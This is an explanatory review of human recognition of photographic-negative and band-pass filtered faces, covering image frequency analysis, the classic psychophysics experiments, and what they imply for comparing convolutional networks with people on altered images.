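# Human recognition of band-pass filtered and photographic-negative images, and what it implies for machine vision benchmarks

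## What negation and filtering do to an image

A photographic negative swaps the light and dark in a picture. A filtered picture has lost fine detail or broad areas of light and shade. Neither change alters what object the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. Psychologists have used negatives and filtered pictures since 1970 to find out what people rely on when they recognise faces and objects. Since 2017 computer scientists have tried the same changes on neural networks, programs that learn to classify pictures from labelled examples, and the networks have often lost far more accuracy than people do.

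Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, argue that a network can score well on new pictures either because it has learned something general about the objects or because the training and test pictures share superficial statistics. In the second case, the score holds only while the statistics match. Changing the statistics while keeping the objects recognisable to people should distinguish the two cases. This argument depends on people recognising the changed pictures, which Jo and Bengio support with sample images rather than an experiment with viewers. They also warn that comparing a network's generalisation with a person's is unfair, because a person has seen objects under an enormous range of lighting, viewpoints and partial concealment. A network's failure may therefore come from a narrow training set as much as from the way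 networks work.

### An image as a sum of waves

A grey digital image is a grid of numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. It is also a sum of waves. In an example from *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987), the strengths of 9 sine waves and 9 cosine waves describe a row of 18 pixels as completely as its 18 brightness values do. In a full picture, each wave is a set of parallel light and dark stripes running across the whole frame at some angle. It has a spatial frequency (how closely the stripes are packed), an amplitude (how far they depart from the average grey) and a phase (where the light stripes fall).

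Four pixels are enough to see this. Take a row with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.4. It is the sum of three parts:

- the mean grey, 0.4 everywhere;
- a coarse wave with one cycle per row: −0.4, 0, +0.4, 0;
- a fine wave with two cycles per row: +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1.

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark repetitions, or cycles, over a stated distance. For pictures of faces, that distance is usually the width of the whole image or of the face. If a face fills half the width of a photograph, 20 cycles per image are 10 cycles per face width. Cropping the photograph changes the number of cycles per image but not the number per face width. Vision laboratories also use cycles per degree of visual angle, which depends on how far away the viewer sits. Frequencies from two experiments must be in the same unit before they can be compared. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999),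 in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, counted cycles per object height. Their faces were 198 pixels high and 140 wide, so 8.8 cycles per face height is only about 6.2 cycles per face width.

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the coarse and fine waves in the row of four pixels are one octave apart. In *The responses of neurons in the cortex in the superior temporal sulcus*, Rolls, Baylis and Hasselmo (1987) filtered photographs of faces into bands one octave wide, beginning with 2 to 4 cycles per image and ending with 64 to 128, and recorded how neurons in monkeys responded to each band.

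An image's power spectrum lists the power, or squared amplitude, of the waves at each frequency and leaves out their phase. It records how much contrast there is at each scale but not where it lies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) notes that large structures such as tree trunks put power at low frequencies, and fine ones such as leaves put it at high frequencies.

Photographs of ordinary scenes have similar power spectra. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the spectra of 12,000 small patches and found that power fell roughly with the inverse square of frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for the spectra of a photograph from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) says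 this regularity has been in the literature since 1987 and explains it by describing scenes as collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

Natural images hold "most of their power at low frequencies" in the sense that a small fraction of the waves, those at the lowest frequencies, carries most of it. Each individual wave gets weaker as frequency rises, but there are more of them, because a two-dimensional picture has room for stripes at more distinct angles and spacings. Each higher octave has four times as many waves with a quarter of the power each, so under an exact inverse-square law every octave holds the same total. In an image that runs from 1 to 128 cycles, a span of seven octaves, the four octaves below 16 cycles hold four sevenths of the power in about one sixty-fourth of the waves. A filter that keeps only those four octaves therefore removes nearly all the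 waves but leaves over half the image's contrast.

### Low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters

To filter an image, a program splits it into waves of different frequencies, sets the unwanted amplitudes to zero or near zero, and adds the remaining waves back together. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a limit. With a limit of a few cycles per face width, it turns a face into a blur with dark patches at the eyes and mouth and a lighter forehead and cheeks. A high-pass filter keeps the frequencies above a limit, and turns the same face into a grey field with thin light and dark fringes along the eyelids, nostrils and lips. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two limits.

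A filter's limits can be sharp or gradual. Jo and Bengio make a sharp low-pass filter by deleting every wave outside a disc at the centre of the frequency plane, where the low frequencies are. *FIAEs in Famous Faces are Mediated by Type of Processing* uses a gradual band-pass filter, the product of a low-pass and a high-pass filter. Despite their labels, its "low-pass" and "high-pass" faces are both band-passed, with half-octave bands centred on 7.08 and 14.15 cycles per face respectively.

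A high-pass filter also removes the mean, because the mean is the wave of frequency zero. In the row of four pixels, only +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 would remain, and no screen can show a negative brightness. Peli (1992) points out in *Perception and interpretation of high-pass filtered images* that someone has to add a uniform grey before the result can be displayed as an image.

Peli also found that a girl's mouth, a feature on the scale of about 2 cycles per picture, remained plainly visible after he removed everything below 14 cycles per picture from a photograph of her face. His explanation is that the strength of the fine detail still rises and falls across the picture in step with the missing coarse pattern. The eye's response to light is not proportional to the light's intensity, and a response of that kind can recover the coarse pattern from this variation. Peli called the idea controversial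 among vision scientists. Whatever the explanation, we should not assume that removing low frequencies from an image removes all information about large shapes.

### The algebra of negation

Negation replaces each pixel value x by 1 − x. In a colour image the rule applies separately to red, green and blue, so red turns to cyan. Here is the same row of four pixels before and after:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mean |
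|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Deviation from mean | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Deviation from new mean | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 |

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a photographic negative replaces each value x with 1 − x. If x = m + d, where m is the image's mean and d is the pixel's deviation from it, the new value is 1 − (m + d) = (1 − m) − d. Negation therefore changes the mean from m to 1 − m and reverses the sign of every deviation without changing its size.

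Negation leaves an image's power spectrum unchanged, apart from the mean. It flips the sign of each wave that makes up the image, turning light stripes dark and dark stripes light, which is the same as shifting the wave by half a cycle. This changes the wave's phase but not its amplitude, and power depends only on amplitude.

Negation also leaves edges where they were. The steps between neighbouring pixels in the original row are +0.2, +0.6 and −0.6, and in the negative they are −0.2, −0.6 and +0.6. The big steps still lie on either side of the third pixel. Negation reverses contrast polarity, meaning which side of an edge is lighter. Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, stress how regular polarity is in faces, where the eyes are darker than the forehead and cheeks under nearly all natural lighting. In a negative, the eyes are lighter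 instead.

Filtering and negation give the same image in either order, except for a possible difference in mean grey. Removing the fine wave from the original row gives 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, whose negative is 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6. Removing the fine wave from the negative row gives the same four numbers. With a high-pass filter, the two orders can differ by a uniform grey, depending on how much grey the experimenter adds back. An experimenter can therefore describe "a negative face between 8 and 16 cycles per face width" without giving the order of operations.

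Negation changes the overall distribution of greys. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* describes the typical case, in which a face photograph made up mostly of bright pixels becomes one made up mostly of dark pixels. This change alone could cause errors in a network that had learned only how bright its training pictures usually are.

The result about the power spectrum depends on negation being a linear change of grey levels. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* notes that a nonlinear change can alter an image's spectrum considerably, even if it preserves the order of the grey levels and leaves the picture looking the same. The general fall-off of power with frequency is more robust. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes a test in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced a set of greyscale photographs to pure black and white. Power falls with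 frequency f as 1/f^(2 − η), and the correction η moved only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Filtering changes an image's power spectrum but keeps the polarity of every wave it leaves in, whereas negation reverses the polarity of every wave and leaves the power spectrum unchanged above frequency zero. A changed power spectrum therefore cannot explain a network's failure on negatives, and reversed polarity cannot explain its failure on low-pass images, so a result from one test does not carry over to the other.

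Jo and Bengio preferred filtering to negation because negatives were already known to be hard for people to recognize, so a network's failure on them is weaker evidence of a fault specific to machines. They relied partly on *Recognition of Positive and Negative Bandpass-filtered Images* (Hayes, Morrone and Burr, 1986), which traced the difficulty of negative faces to their low frequencies. This objection to negatives may not apply to objects other than faces.

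### Measuring recognition in people and in networks

The most direct way to measure recognition is to ask for a name. Gilad and colleagues showed participants altered photographs of 24 celebrities and asked who each one was. They then showed the normal photographs to find out which celebrities each participant knew, and scored only those. Otherwise, a participant's failure to name an unfamiliar celebrity would have been blamed on the alteration. Guessing hardly helps in this task because there are so many possible answers.

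In a forced-choice task, participants must pick from a fixed list, so guessing helps. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50 per cent with two options and 10 per cent with ten. Gold and colleagues showed observers a face or a letter in flickering noise for 427 milliseconds, then had them click on one of ten small unfiltered pictures. A score of 40 per cent in this task is four times chance, though it would be poor in a naming task with familiar faces.

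Gold and colleagues varied the contrast of the picture to find each observer's threshold, the contrast at which the observer reached 67 per cent correct. They then worked out the threshold of an ideal observer, a calculation that compares the noisy picture with all ten candidates and chooses the best match, and so does as well as the stimulus allows. They needed this comparison because a filter might leave ten faces physically almost identical, and then nobody could tell them apart. If the ideal observer succeeds where people fail, the picture contained information that people did not use.

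The networks in the early comparisons were convolutional networks, or CNNs. A CNN passes a small grid of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, which gives a map of where a certain local pattern occurs. Engineers also call these grids filters, but the network learns their weights from examples, whereas an experimenter chooses the band of a band-pass filter. Each layer has many grids, and the next layer applies its own to the resulting maps. The last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

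The network's weights start out random, so its answers are worthless at first. During training, a program feeds it labelled pictures, measures how wrong its scores are and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Jo and Bengio trained networks of 92 and 200 layers this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, going through the training set 100 times. The training also used mirror images and slightly shifted crops, but no negatives.

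Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on pictures withheld from training. These usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and share their statistics. To test the effect of an alteration, the experimenter applies it to the withheld pictures, keeps their labels and runs the trained network again. Jo and Bengio call the largest difference between a network's accuracies on the various test sets its generalisation gap. A CNN must always choose one of its classes, so its task is closer to forced choice than to naming, and the chance level on CIFAR-10 is also 10 per cent. Its accuracy on full-contrast pictures is a different quantity from a human contrast threshold, so one cannot meaningfully be subtracted from the other.

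## The first experiments on faces in photographic negative

In 1970 Ruth Ellen Galper, a psychologist at Yeshiva University in New York, published a small experiment on how well people remember faces they have seen in negative. The experiment followed her work on upside-down faces. In *Recognition of faces*, Hochberg and Galper (1967) had found that people recognise upright photographs of faces more accurately than inverted ones. They took this as a sign that people do not store a face simply as a pattern, since an upside-down photograph contains the same pattern as an upright one.

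Galper saw a gap in that argument. The details that distinguish one face from another may lie mostly in its upper part, and people may look mainly at the upper part of any picture they are trying to memorise. Turning a face upside down would then move the eyes to where people look less, and any set of patterns with its useful details near the top would suffer in the same way. A negative avoids this problem because every feature stays in place. Galper also had another reason for choosing negatives. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had speculated in 1940 that upside-down faces are hard to recognise because viewers cannot make out their expressions, and there was informal evidence that expressions are hard to read in negatives too.

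### Remembering strangers

Galper took 50 photographs of women from a college yearbook, leaving out anyone with glasses, distinctive clothing or a distinctive background, and printed each one as a positive and as a negative. She tested 24 students in three groups of eight. Each student looked through 35 photographs at their own pace, knowing that they would have to recognise the women later. Immediately afterwards, the student saw 15 pairs of faces, each with one from the 35 and one new, and picked the one they had seen before. One group saw only positives, another saw only negatives, and the third studied negatives and then chose between positives.

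| Studied | Tested | Mean errors out of 15 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.375 | 97.5% |
| Negative | Negative | 3.750 | 75.0% |
| Negative | Positive | 4.125 | 72.5% |

Each group made 120 choices, so these means correspond to 3, 30 and 33 errors, compared with about 60 expected from guessing. Students who had studied negatives did reliably better than guessing and reliably worse than students who saw only positives. With two options, 75 per cent is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so it does not compare directly with the accuracy of a network that chooses among ten classes. Negation may also impair recognition more than the table shows, because the students who saw only positives made almost no errors and a harder test might have separated the groups further.

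The results from students who studied negatives and were tested on positives help show where the errors arise. Someone who sees negatives at both stages may take in too little during study, or may remember the face well but struggle to recognise it in the test picture. Testing with ordinary positives removes the second difficulty, yet these students did no better than those who saw negatives throughout. The switch itself might have confused them, but the students who saw only negatives made nearly as many errors without switching.

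Galper concluded that what people store from a negative is strongly tied to the negative form and does not translate easily into a positive. Her results give this little support. If she were right, then among students who had studied negatives, those tested on negatives should have made clearly fewer errors than those tested on positives, but the two groups made 30 and 33 errors. A simpler explanation is that the students stored less useful information from negatives. Groups of eight are too small to settle the matter, because with the spread of scores Galper reports, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about two errors per student in either direction.

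Turning faces upside down may affect recognition differently. In their 1967 abstract, Hochberg and Galper reported no significant loss when people studied inverted faces and then recognised upright ones, compared with when both were upright. But Galper wrote in 1970 that the same study had found a loss.

Luria and Strauss (1978), in *Comparison of eye movements over faces in photographic positives and negatives*, repeated the comparison with a different kind of test. Two men and two women studied 16 official portraits of physicians and nurses at a US Navy medical centre, all in the same pose, uniform and cap. They then looked at 48 portraits one at a time and judged whether each had been among the 16. Out of 192 judgements for each kind of picture, they made 19 errors with positives and 37 with negatives. All four did worse with negatives, but with so few people the difference was not significant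 at the usual 5 per cent level.

Luria and Strauss suspected that people do badly with negatives because they look at the wrong details, so they tracked their viewers' eye movements. While learning the faces, the viewers averaged 28.8 fixations (pauses of the gaze) on each negative and 19.3 on each positive. With negatives, a larger share of the fixations went to the cheeks and to the caps, which were all identical. But the viewer whose fixations on the eyes, nose and mouth increased most also had the highest error rate, and across the four viewers the number of fixations was unrelated to errors. Looking more at the right features evidently did not make up for the reversed greys.

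### Naming familiar faces

Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information*, point out that Galper's kind of task does not separate memory for a picture from recognition of a face. Her students saw the same photograph at study and at test, so they could have picked it out by an odd curl of hair or a patch of glare. Using famous faces largely avoids this problem, because viewers have learned them from many different pictures. It also tests a case that Galper left out, in which people learn a face in positive and then have to recognise it in negative.

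In *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?*, Phillips (1972) showed 16 undergraduates slides of 16 well-known men, including Harold Wilson, Richard Nixon and Alfred Hitchcock. He chose pictures without beards, moustaches or glasses, set against a black background and cropped at the neck to hide clothing. The students had up to 15 seconds to write down each man's surname, or a description that fitted only him.

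Phillips prepared a normal positive and a normal negative of every face. He then copied each photograph onto lith film, a high-contrast film that turns dark greys black and light greys white, and made a positive and a negative from that copy. Each student saw four men in each of the four versions, and Phillips varied which men appeared in which version so that every face appeared equally often in each.

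| Version | Mean correct out of 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal positive | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| Normal negative | 1.1 | 27.5% |
| Lith positive | 1.9 | 47.5% |
| Lith negative | 0.6 | 15.0% |

Twelve of the 16 students scored higher on the normal positives than on the normal negatives, and the other four scored the same on both. In a naming task, even 27.5 per cent means that negatives preserve some of what identifies a face. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because Phillips doesn't describe a check like the one Gilad and colleagues used decades later to find out which faces each participant knew. Students may have failed to name some positives because they didn't know the men. That should not affect the differences between versions much, because every face appeared equally often in each.

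Bruce and Langton found in pilot work that free naming produced scores too low to be useful. They therefore let 16 students look over a list of the celebrities' names for about two minutes before showing them 28 famous faces for 5 seconds each. The students named 94.6 per cent of upright positives and 55.4 per cent of upright negatives. The easier conditions had raised both scores, but negation still lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

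The same experiment included upside-down faces. Students named 70.4 per cent of them in positive and 25.1 per cent in negative, so inversion reduced recognition less than negation did, and the two together reduced it more than either alone. Bruce and Langton considered this consistent with inversion and negation causing separate difficulties. If they are right, Galper's result supports the earlier one on inverted faces less directly than she supposed. She had used negation to check that the effect of inversion revealed something about faces, but the two changes may disrupt different parts of the recognition process.

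### Expression, shadow and greys

By 1972 psychologists had three explanations for why faces are hard to recognize in photographic negative, and Phillips set them out together. Galper proposed that faces lose their expression in negative. She observed that people almost always notice the expression of a face in a normal photograph, and suggested that they may store faces partly by expression. Phillips reports that Galper and Hochberg argued in 1971 that expression does contribute to recognition. He had doubts because expressions change from moment to moment, which makes them an unreliable guide to who someone is.

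Galper did not measure how well her students read expressions. Luria and Strauss cite a 1974 study by Sorce and Campos which confirmed that people read expressions less well in negatives, but that does not show that this loss causes the errors in recognition. Luria and Strauss's own results with navy portraits are better evidence, and they count against Galper's explanation. The sitters' expressions were nearly uniform, so expression can have helped little even in the positives, but viewers still made almost twice as many errors with the negatives. Phillips's results also count somewhat against her explanation. His students had to identify men they had seen with many expressions, so the expression in one photograph should have mattered less than in Galper's task, where the same picture appeared twice.

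Another explanation was that viewers misread shadows. Shadows help people judge the three-dimensional shape of a face, and in a negative the shadows are light. Luria and Strauss doubted that this fully explained the difficulty, because people also have trouble recognising faces of other races in photographs with normal shadows. That shows that something besides shadow can make faces hard to recognise, but it doesn't rule out reversed shadows as the cause of the difficulty with negatives.

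Phillips designed his lith pictures to test the remaining explanation, the range of greys. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had suggested in 1971 that the brain's stored description of a pattern is easy to reverse if the pattern is only black and white, but very hard to reverse if the pattern has many tones. Photographs of faces have many tones, whereas printed words and geometric shapes have few or none. Phillips predicted that lith pictures would be harder to recognise than normal ones overall, but that negation would impair recognition of them much less.

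Negation lowered students' scores about as much for lith pictures (1.3 faces out of four) as for normal ones (1.4). As a proportion of the score, the loss was 68 per cent for lith pictures and 56 per cent for normal ones. The score for lith negatives was so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen further, so the true effect on lith pictures may be larger still. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis, in which the greys in the picture itself make it hard to recognise.

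Phillips left room for another form of the grey hypothesis. A viewer who sees a negative of Nixon might try to reverse the remembered face rather than the picture. The remembered face includes greys whatever film the experimenter uses, so lith negatives would be just as hard as normal ones. Famous faces cannot test this version, because people have learned them in full tone. A test would need faces that the participants had seen only in black and white, without greys. Phillips therefore described his result as a major constraint on the hypothesis and did not claim to have refuted it.

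The lith pictures don't rule out the shadow explanation, because lith film keeps the large dark patches of a face, whether from shadow or dark hair, and negation turns them all white. Researchers later put more weight on reversed pigmentation, as *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* recounts, and on the region around the eyes, as in Sormaz's (2013) experiments.

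One early study found that negation did not make faces harder to match. In 1971 Bradshaw and Wallace timed people as they searched rows of Identi-kit faces for identical pairs. Police assemble these faces from a stock of drawn features. Phillips reports that negatives took no longer than positives and produced no more false matches. He thought the lack of shadow in the faces might explain this, and Luria and Strauss add that such faces can show only limited expression. Drawn features also contain few greys, so the result is compatible with all three explanations.

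The task may matter as much as the drawings. Someone looking for identical pairs can see both faces and compare the noses, then the mouths, without recognising anybody. According to Lovell's lecture slides, *Face Recognition*, Bradshaw and Wallace found that people decided faster when two faces differed in more ways, and concluded that people compare features one after another. That method should work equally well on negatives. But the drawings probably explain part of the result, since Bruce and Langton cite later work in which people recognised line drawings of faces as readily in negative as in positive, provided the drawings had no shaded or pigmented areas.

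None of these experiments measured how well people recognise anything other than faces in negative. Phillips wrote that words and geometric shapes are known to be easy, and built the grey hypothesis on that contrast, but he did not test either. Galper claimed that her result revealed something specific to faces, but she tested no other kind of picture. Bruce and Langton credit a 1969 study by Yin with showing that turning pictures upside down impairs recognition of faces more than of other material. For negatives, the early researchers relied on everyday experience. They were probably right about words, since people often read white letters on a dark background. But that also gives people practice with reversed print that they rarely get with reversed faces, and telling a square from a triangle is much easier than telling one yearbook portrait from another. Testing whether negation is especially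 harmful to face recognition would require comparing faces with other objects that are equally familiar and equally alike.

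## Band-pass filtered faces in positive and negative

A negative reverses both the broad areas of light and dark in a face and its fine lines, so the early experiments could not show which reversal makes negatives hard to recognise. In 1986 Hayes and colleagues separated the two by filtering photographs of faces into bands 1.5 octaves wide and measuring how well people recognised them in positive and in negative.

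Hayes and colleagues report in their abstract that a single band of spatial frequencies is enough for good recognition if it is centred near 20 cycles per face width. Negation made faces harder to recognise at low spatial frequencies but made no difference at high ones, so they attributed the effect to the low frequencies. The abstract gives no scores and no cutoff between low and high frequencies, so it supports only a general contrast between coarse and fine detail.

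### Why fine detail might survive negation

A 1.5-octave band centred on 20 cycles per face width extends three quarters of an octave each way, from about 12 cycles (20 divided by 2^0.75) to about 34 (20 multiplied by 2^0.75). On a face 14 centimetres wide, the light and dark stripes in this band are between 2 and 6 millimetres across. The band keeps lines around the eyelids and lips but removes the broad contrast between the eye sockets and the forehead.

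A simple calculation, not taken from Hayes and colleagues, suggests why negation might matter less for such fine detail. Negation shifts each wave sideways by half a cycle. At 2 cycles per face width, that is a quarter of the face, or 3.5 centimetres in this example, which could put a light area where an eye socket should be. At 20 cycles per face width, it is only a fortieth of the face, or 3.5 millimetres. The fringes along a lip swap light for dark but stay in almost the right place.

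The calculation is only an illustration. Unlike a regular pattern, a face contains waves that would have to slide by different distances to turn the positive into the negative, so no feature moves as a whole. The calculation also assumes that viewers respond to how far a mark lies from its proper place. A visual system that registered which side of every edge is lighter would be equally sensitive to the reversal at all frequencies.

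Another possible reason comes from Peli's proposal that the eye can recover a missing coarse pattern from fine detail through its nonlinear response to light. The simplest such response includes a term that depends on the square of each pixel's deviation from the mean. Taking the negative changes the sign of each deviation but leaves its square the same, so a coarse pattern recovered from that term would look the same in the positive and the negative. This is only an inference from the algebra, and it holds only if Peli is right.

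Hayes followed up the 1986 experiment in 1988 with two-tone images, which contain only black and white. He again concluded that negation disrupts recognition only if the image contains fairly low frequencies. This helps explain why negation harmed recognition of Phillips's lith pictures about as much as that of his normal photographs, since the large black and white patches in lith pictures have plenty of low-frequency contrast. Line drawings without shading have few such patches, which fits the finding that negation does not harm their recognition.

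An unfiltered negative contains the same fine detail as a high-pass negative. If that detail is enough for good recognition and negation does not harm it, people should be able to recognise a face in an ordinary negative by ignoring the coarse part. Evidently they can't, or can't do it well. Either viewers rely on the coarse part even when it misleads them, or it interferes with their use of the fine detail. Later experiments with noise and with neurons in monkeys are relevant here, although they were designed to answer a different question.

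### The dispute over the best band

Hayes and colleagues put the best band higher than most other researchers did. Gold and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments and found estimates of the centre of the best band for faces ranging from 1 to more than 25 cycles per face. For letters, researchers broadly agreed on a band one or two octaves wide, centred between 2 and 6 cycles per letter.

The experiments on faces altered the pictures in different ways. Tieger and Ganz laid striped patterns over faces to find which stripe spacing most impaired recognition. Rubin and Siegel used low-pass filters, while Schuchard and Rubin used bands of the same width as those Hayes and colleagues used. Fiorentini, Maffei and Sandini compared low-pass with high-pass faces. Costen, Parker and Craw used both filters and pixelisation, which divides a picture into square blocks and gives each block a uniform grey.

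| Experiment | Alteration | Result in the survey by Gold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tieger and Ganz, 1979 | Striped patterns over the face | Most disruption at 17.6 cycles per face width |
| Fiorentini and colleagues, 1983 | Low-pass and high-pass filters | Fewer errors with frequencies above 5 cycles per face width than below 5 |
| Rubin and Siegel, 1984 | Low-pass filters | Threshold accuracy at 1 cycle per face |
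| Hayes and colleagues, 1986 | Bands of 1.5 octaves | Highest accuracy at 20 to 25 cycles per face width |
| Schuchard and Rubin, 1989 | Bands of 1.5 octaves | Equal accuracy across bands |
| Costen and colleagues, 1994 | Low-pass filters, blur and pixelisation | Steep rise in accuracy between 5.5 and 10.5 cycles per face width |
| Costen and colleagues, 1996 | High-pass and low-pass filters, pixelisation | Largest changes in accuracy between 8 and 16 cycles per face width |

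Some of these studies measured different things. Rubin and Siegel measured how much detail people need to reach a set level of accuracy, which may be very little in an easy task. Costen and colleagues looked for the range in which adding or removing detail changes accuracy most. If accuracy jumps when a low-pass limit rises from 8 to 16 cycles per face width, and falls sharply when a high-pass limit rises through the same range, that octave is probably important. But Schuchard and Rubin filtered faces into bands as wide as those of Hayes and colleagues and found no best band, so the choice of filter can't explain every disagreement.

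*The role of high spatial frequencies in face perception* (Fiorentini and colleagues, republished in *Perception* in 2013) needs particular care because it used high-pass faces that contained no very fine detail. The researchers set the highest resolvable frequency at 15 cycles per face width, so a face with everything "above 5" contained frequencies from 5 to 15, a band of about 1.6 octaves. People recognised these faces much more accurately than faces with only the frequencies up to 5.

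When Fiorentini and colleagues moved the cutoff to 8 cycles per face width, people recognised the high-pass faces almost as accurately as the low-pass ones, even though the high-pass faces covered slightly less than an octave (8 to 15 cycles) and had far less contrast energy. The result shows that fine detail is not redundant, and it closely fits Costen and colleagues' range of 8 to 16. It can't show whether the band from 12 to 34 that Hayes and colleagues favoured would have been better still, because more than half of that band, measured in octaves, lies above 15.

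Entzmann (2023) summarises previous work as showing that face identification depends on frequencies between 7 and 16 cycles per face. Many results fall in this range, but the summary leaves out how much they depend on the task and on how experimenters test a band's importance.

### Filtering and noise masking

Band-pass filtering tests whether a band is sufficient for recognition. Noise masking instead keeps the whole face and adds random light and dark variation within one band, to test how much recognition suffers when that band becomes unreliable.

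Filtering and adding noise can give different results when a face carries the same information in two bands. Suppose a coarse band and a fine band each contain enough to identify someone. People can recognise the face when filtering leaves only one of the bands, so both look important. If noise is added to one band, they can use the other, so neither looks important. The opposite can happen if recognition depends on combining bands. Neither band would then be enough alone, but noise in either would make recognition much worse.

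Näsänen (1999), in *Spatial frequency bandwidth used in the recognition of facial images*, added narrow bands of noise to faces and measured how strong the face had to be relative to the noise for people to recognise it. He worked out how sensitive recognition is to each part of the spectrum from how this threshold changed with the frequency of the noise. Sensitivity was greatest between 8 and 13 cycles per face width, and the range people used was just under two octaves wide. This agrees well with Costen and colleagues' filtering results, but less well with the peak at 20 to 25 that Hayes and colleagues found.

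Vida and Maurer (2015), in *A comparison of spatial frequency tuning for judgments of eye gaze*, used a similar method with four trained participants, who learned to tell two men apart and two women apart. The researchers then covered the faces with noise about 1.6 octaves wide, centred on one of ten frequencies from 2.8 to 64 cycles per face width. A computer lowered the contrast of the face after three correct answers in a row and raised it after each error, a procedure that settles at the contrast where people are 79 per cent correct. Participants needed the most contrast when the noise was centred at about 11 to 16 cycles per face width. When they judged whether the same faces were looking left or right, they needed the most contrast with noise at about 23 cycles. The best band therefore depends on the task as well as the face.

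Masking results also depend on how experimenters set the strength of the noise. Vida and Maurer kept its overall contrast constant, so each doubling of the centre frequency spread the same noise power over four times as many waves. Power per wave fell about 500-fold from the lowest-frequency mask to the highest, which may partly explain why high-frequency noise seems harmless. The drop in power can't explain why judgements of identity and gaze differ, because Vida and Maurer used the same noise for both.

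Recognition can also depend on which frequencies were in the picture people studied. In most experiments with famous or familiar faces, viewers have learned the face with all its frequencies and must recognise it from some of them. *The effects of spatial frequency overlap on face recognition*, by Liu, Collin, Rainville and Chaudhuri, reports experiments in which both of the pictures that people had to compare or remember were filtered. Performance improved when the two pictures shared a wider range of frequencies and when the centre frequencies were higher.

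In his doctoral thesis, *Effects of Spatial Frequency Overlap on Face and Object Recognition*, which includes five of these experiments and two others, Collin (2000) concluded that the band itself had little effect on face recognition, whereas small changes in overlap had significant effects. Overlap mattered less for objects. If he is right, the middle band's apparent advantage comes partly from how well it matches what people have stored in memory, and a viewer who had studied only coarse faces might do best with coarse faces at test. However, the effect of centre frequency in the published paper suggests that the band still matters somewhat.

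Collin also tested an objection to the older experiments. Fiorentini and colleagues, among others, used slides or similar displays whose brightness was not proportional to the filter's output. Such displays add frequencies that the experimenter meant to remove. Collin found that this generally made little difference to recognition, so he had moderate confidence in the older results.

### Missing information and unused information

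Gold and colleagues used an ideal observer to determine whether a filter had removed the information that identifies a face or left information that people can't use, since accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

The ten faces belonged to members of a university psychology department whom the participants knew well. The models wore caps to hold back their hair, and the researchers cropped the photographs to the inner face. They also gave all ten faces the same average power spectrum, so nobody could identify a face from the amount of contrast at each scale. The faces then differed only in the phases of their component waves. The researchers treated the ten letters the same way.

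The researchers then took four steps:

1. They filtered each face and letter into seven bands one octave wide and four bands two octaves wide, and kept an unfiltered version.
2. They measured each person's contrast threshold for these pictures in flickering noise.
3. They found the ideal observer's threshold with a program that multiplied the noisy picture pixel by pixel with each of the ten possible filtered pictures, added up the products and chose the picture with the largest sum.
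4. They divided the ideal observer's threshold by the person's, with both expressed as contrast energy, which is proportional to the square of contrast.

The last step gives the person's efficiency. If the ideal observer needs 1 unit of energy and a person needs 100, the person's efficiency is 1 per cent. If a filter makes the ten faces harder to tell apart, the ideal observer's threshold rises, and efficiency stays the same as long as the person's threshold rises in proportion. Efficiency falls only if the person makes worse use of the information that remains.

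With two-octave bands, three people could identify letters in all four bands and faces in all but the lowest. Their efficiency with faces was highest, at 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, in the band centred on 6.2 cycles per face height, where it was about as high as with unfiltered faces. It fell by a factor of 3 to 16 as the centre rose to 49.5. Efficiency with letters also peaked at 6.2 but fell by at most a factor of about 3 in the lowest and highest bands.

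One-octave bands produced a bigger difference between faces and letters. Two people could identify the letters in every band except the highest. Both could identify faces in the band centred on 17.5 cycles per face height. One could also identify faces in the band centred on 8.8, but never got more than about 75 per cent right. Neither could identify faces in the other five bands. The ideal observer succeeded in every band, so the filters had left enough information to distinguish the ten pictures.

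Gold and colleagues checked whether identification had failed in some bands because their screens could not show the faces with enough contrast. They calculated the contrast people would need if they were as efficient with faces as with letters, and the screens could display it in every band. They also showed one person the faces at full contrast without noise, and this person still performed close to chance in the bands where identification had failed before.

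The one-octave band that both people could use converts to about 9 to 17.5 cycles per face width. This is almost the same as the band in the high-pass faces of Fiorentini and colleagues and the range of Costen and colleagues. The match is approximate because an inner face without ears is narrower than a whole head.

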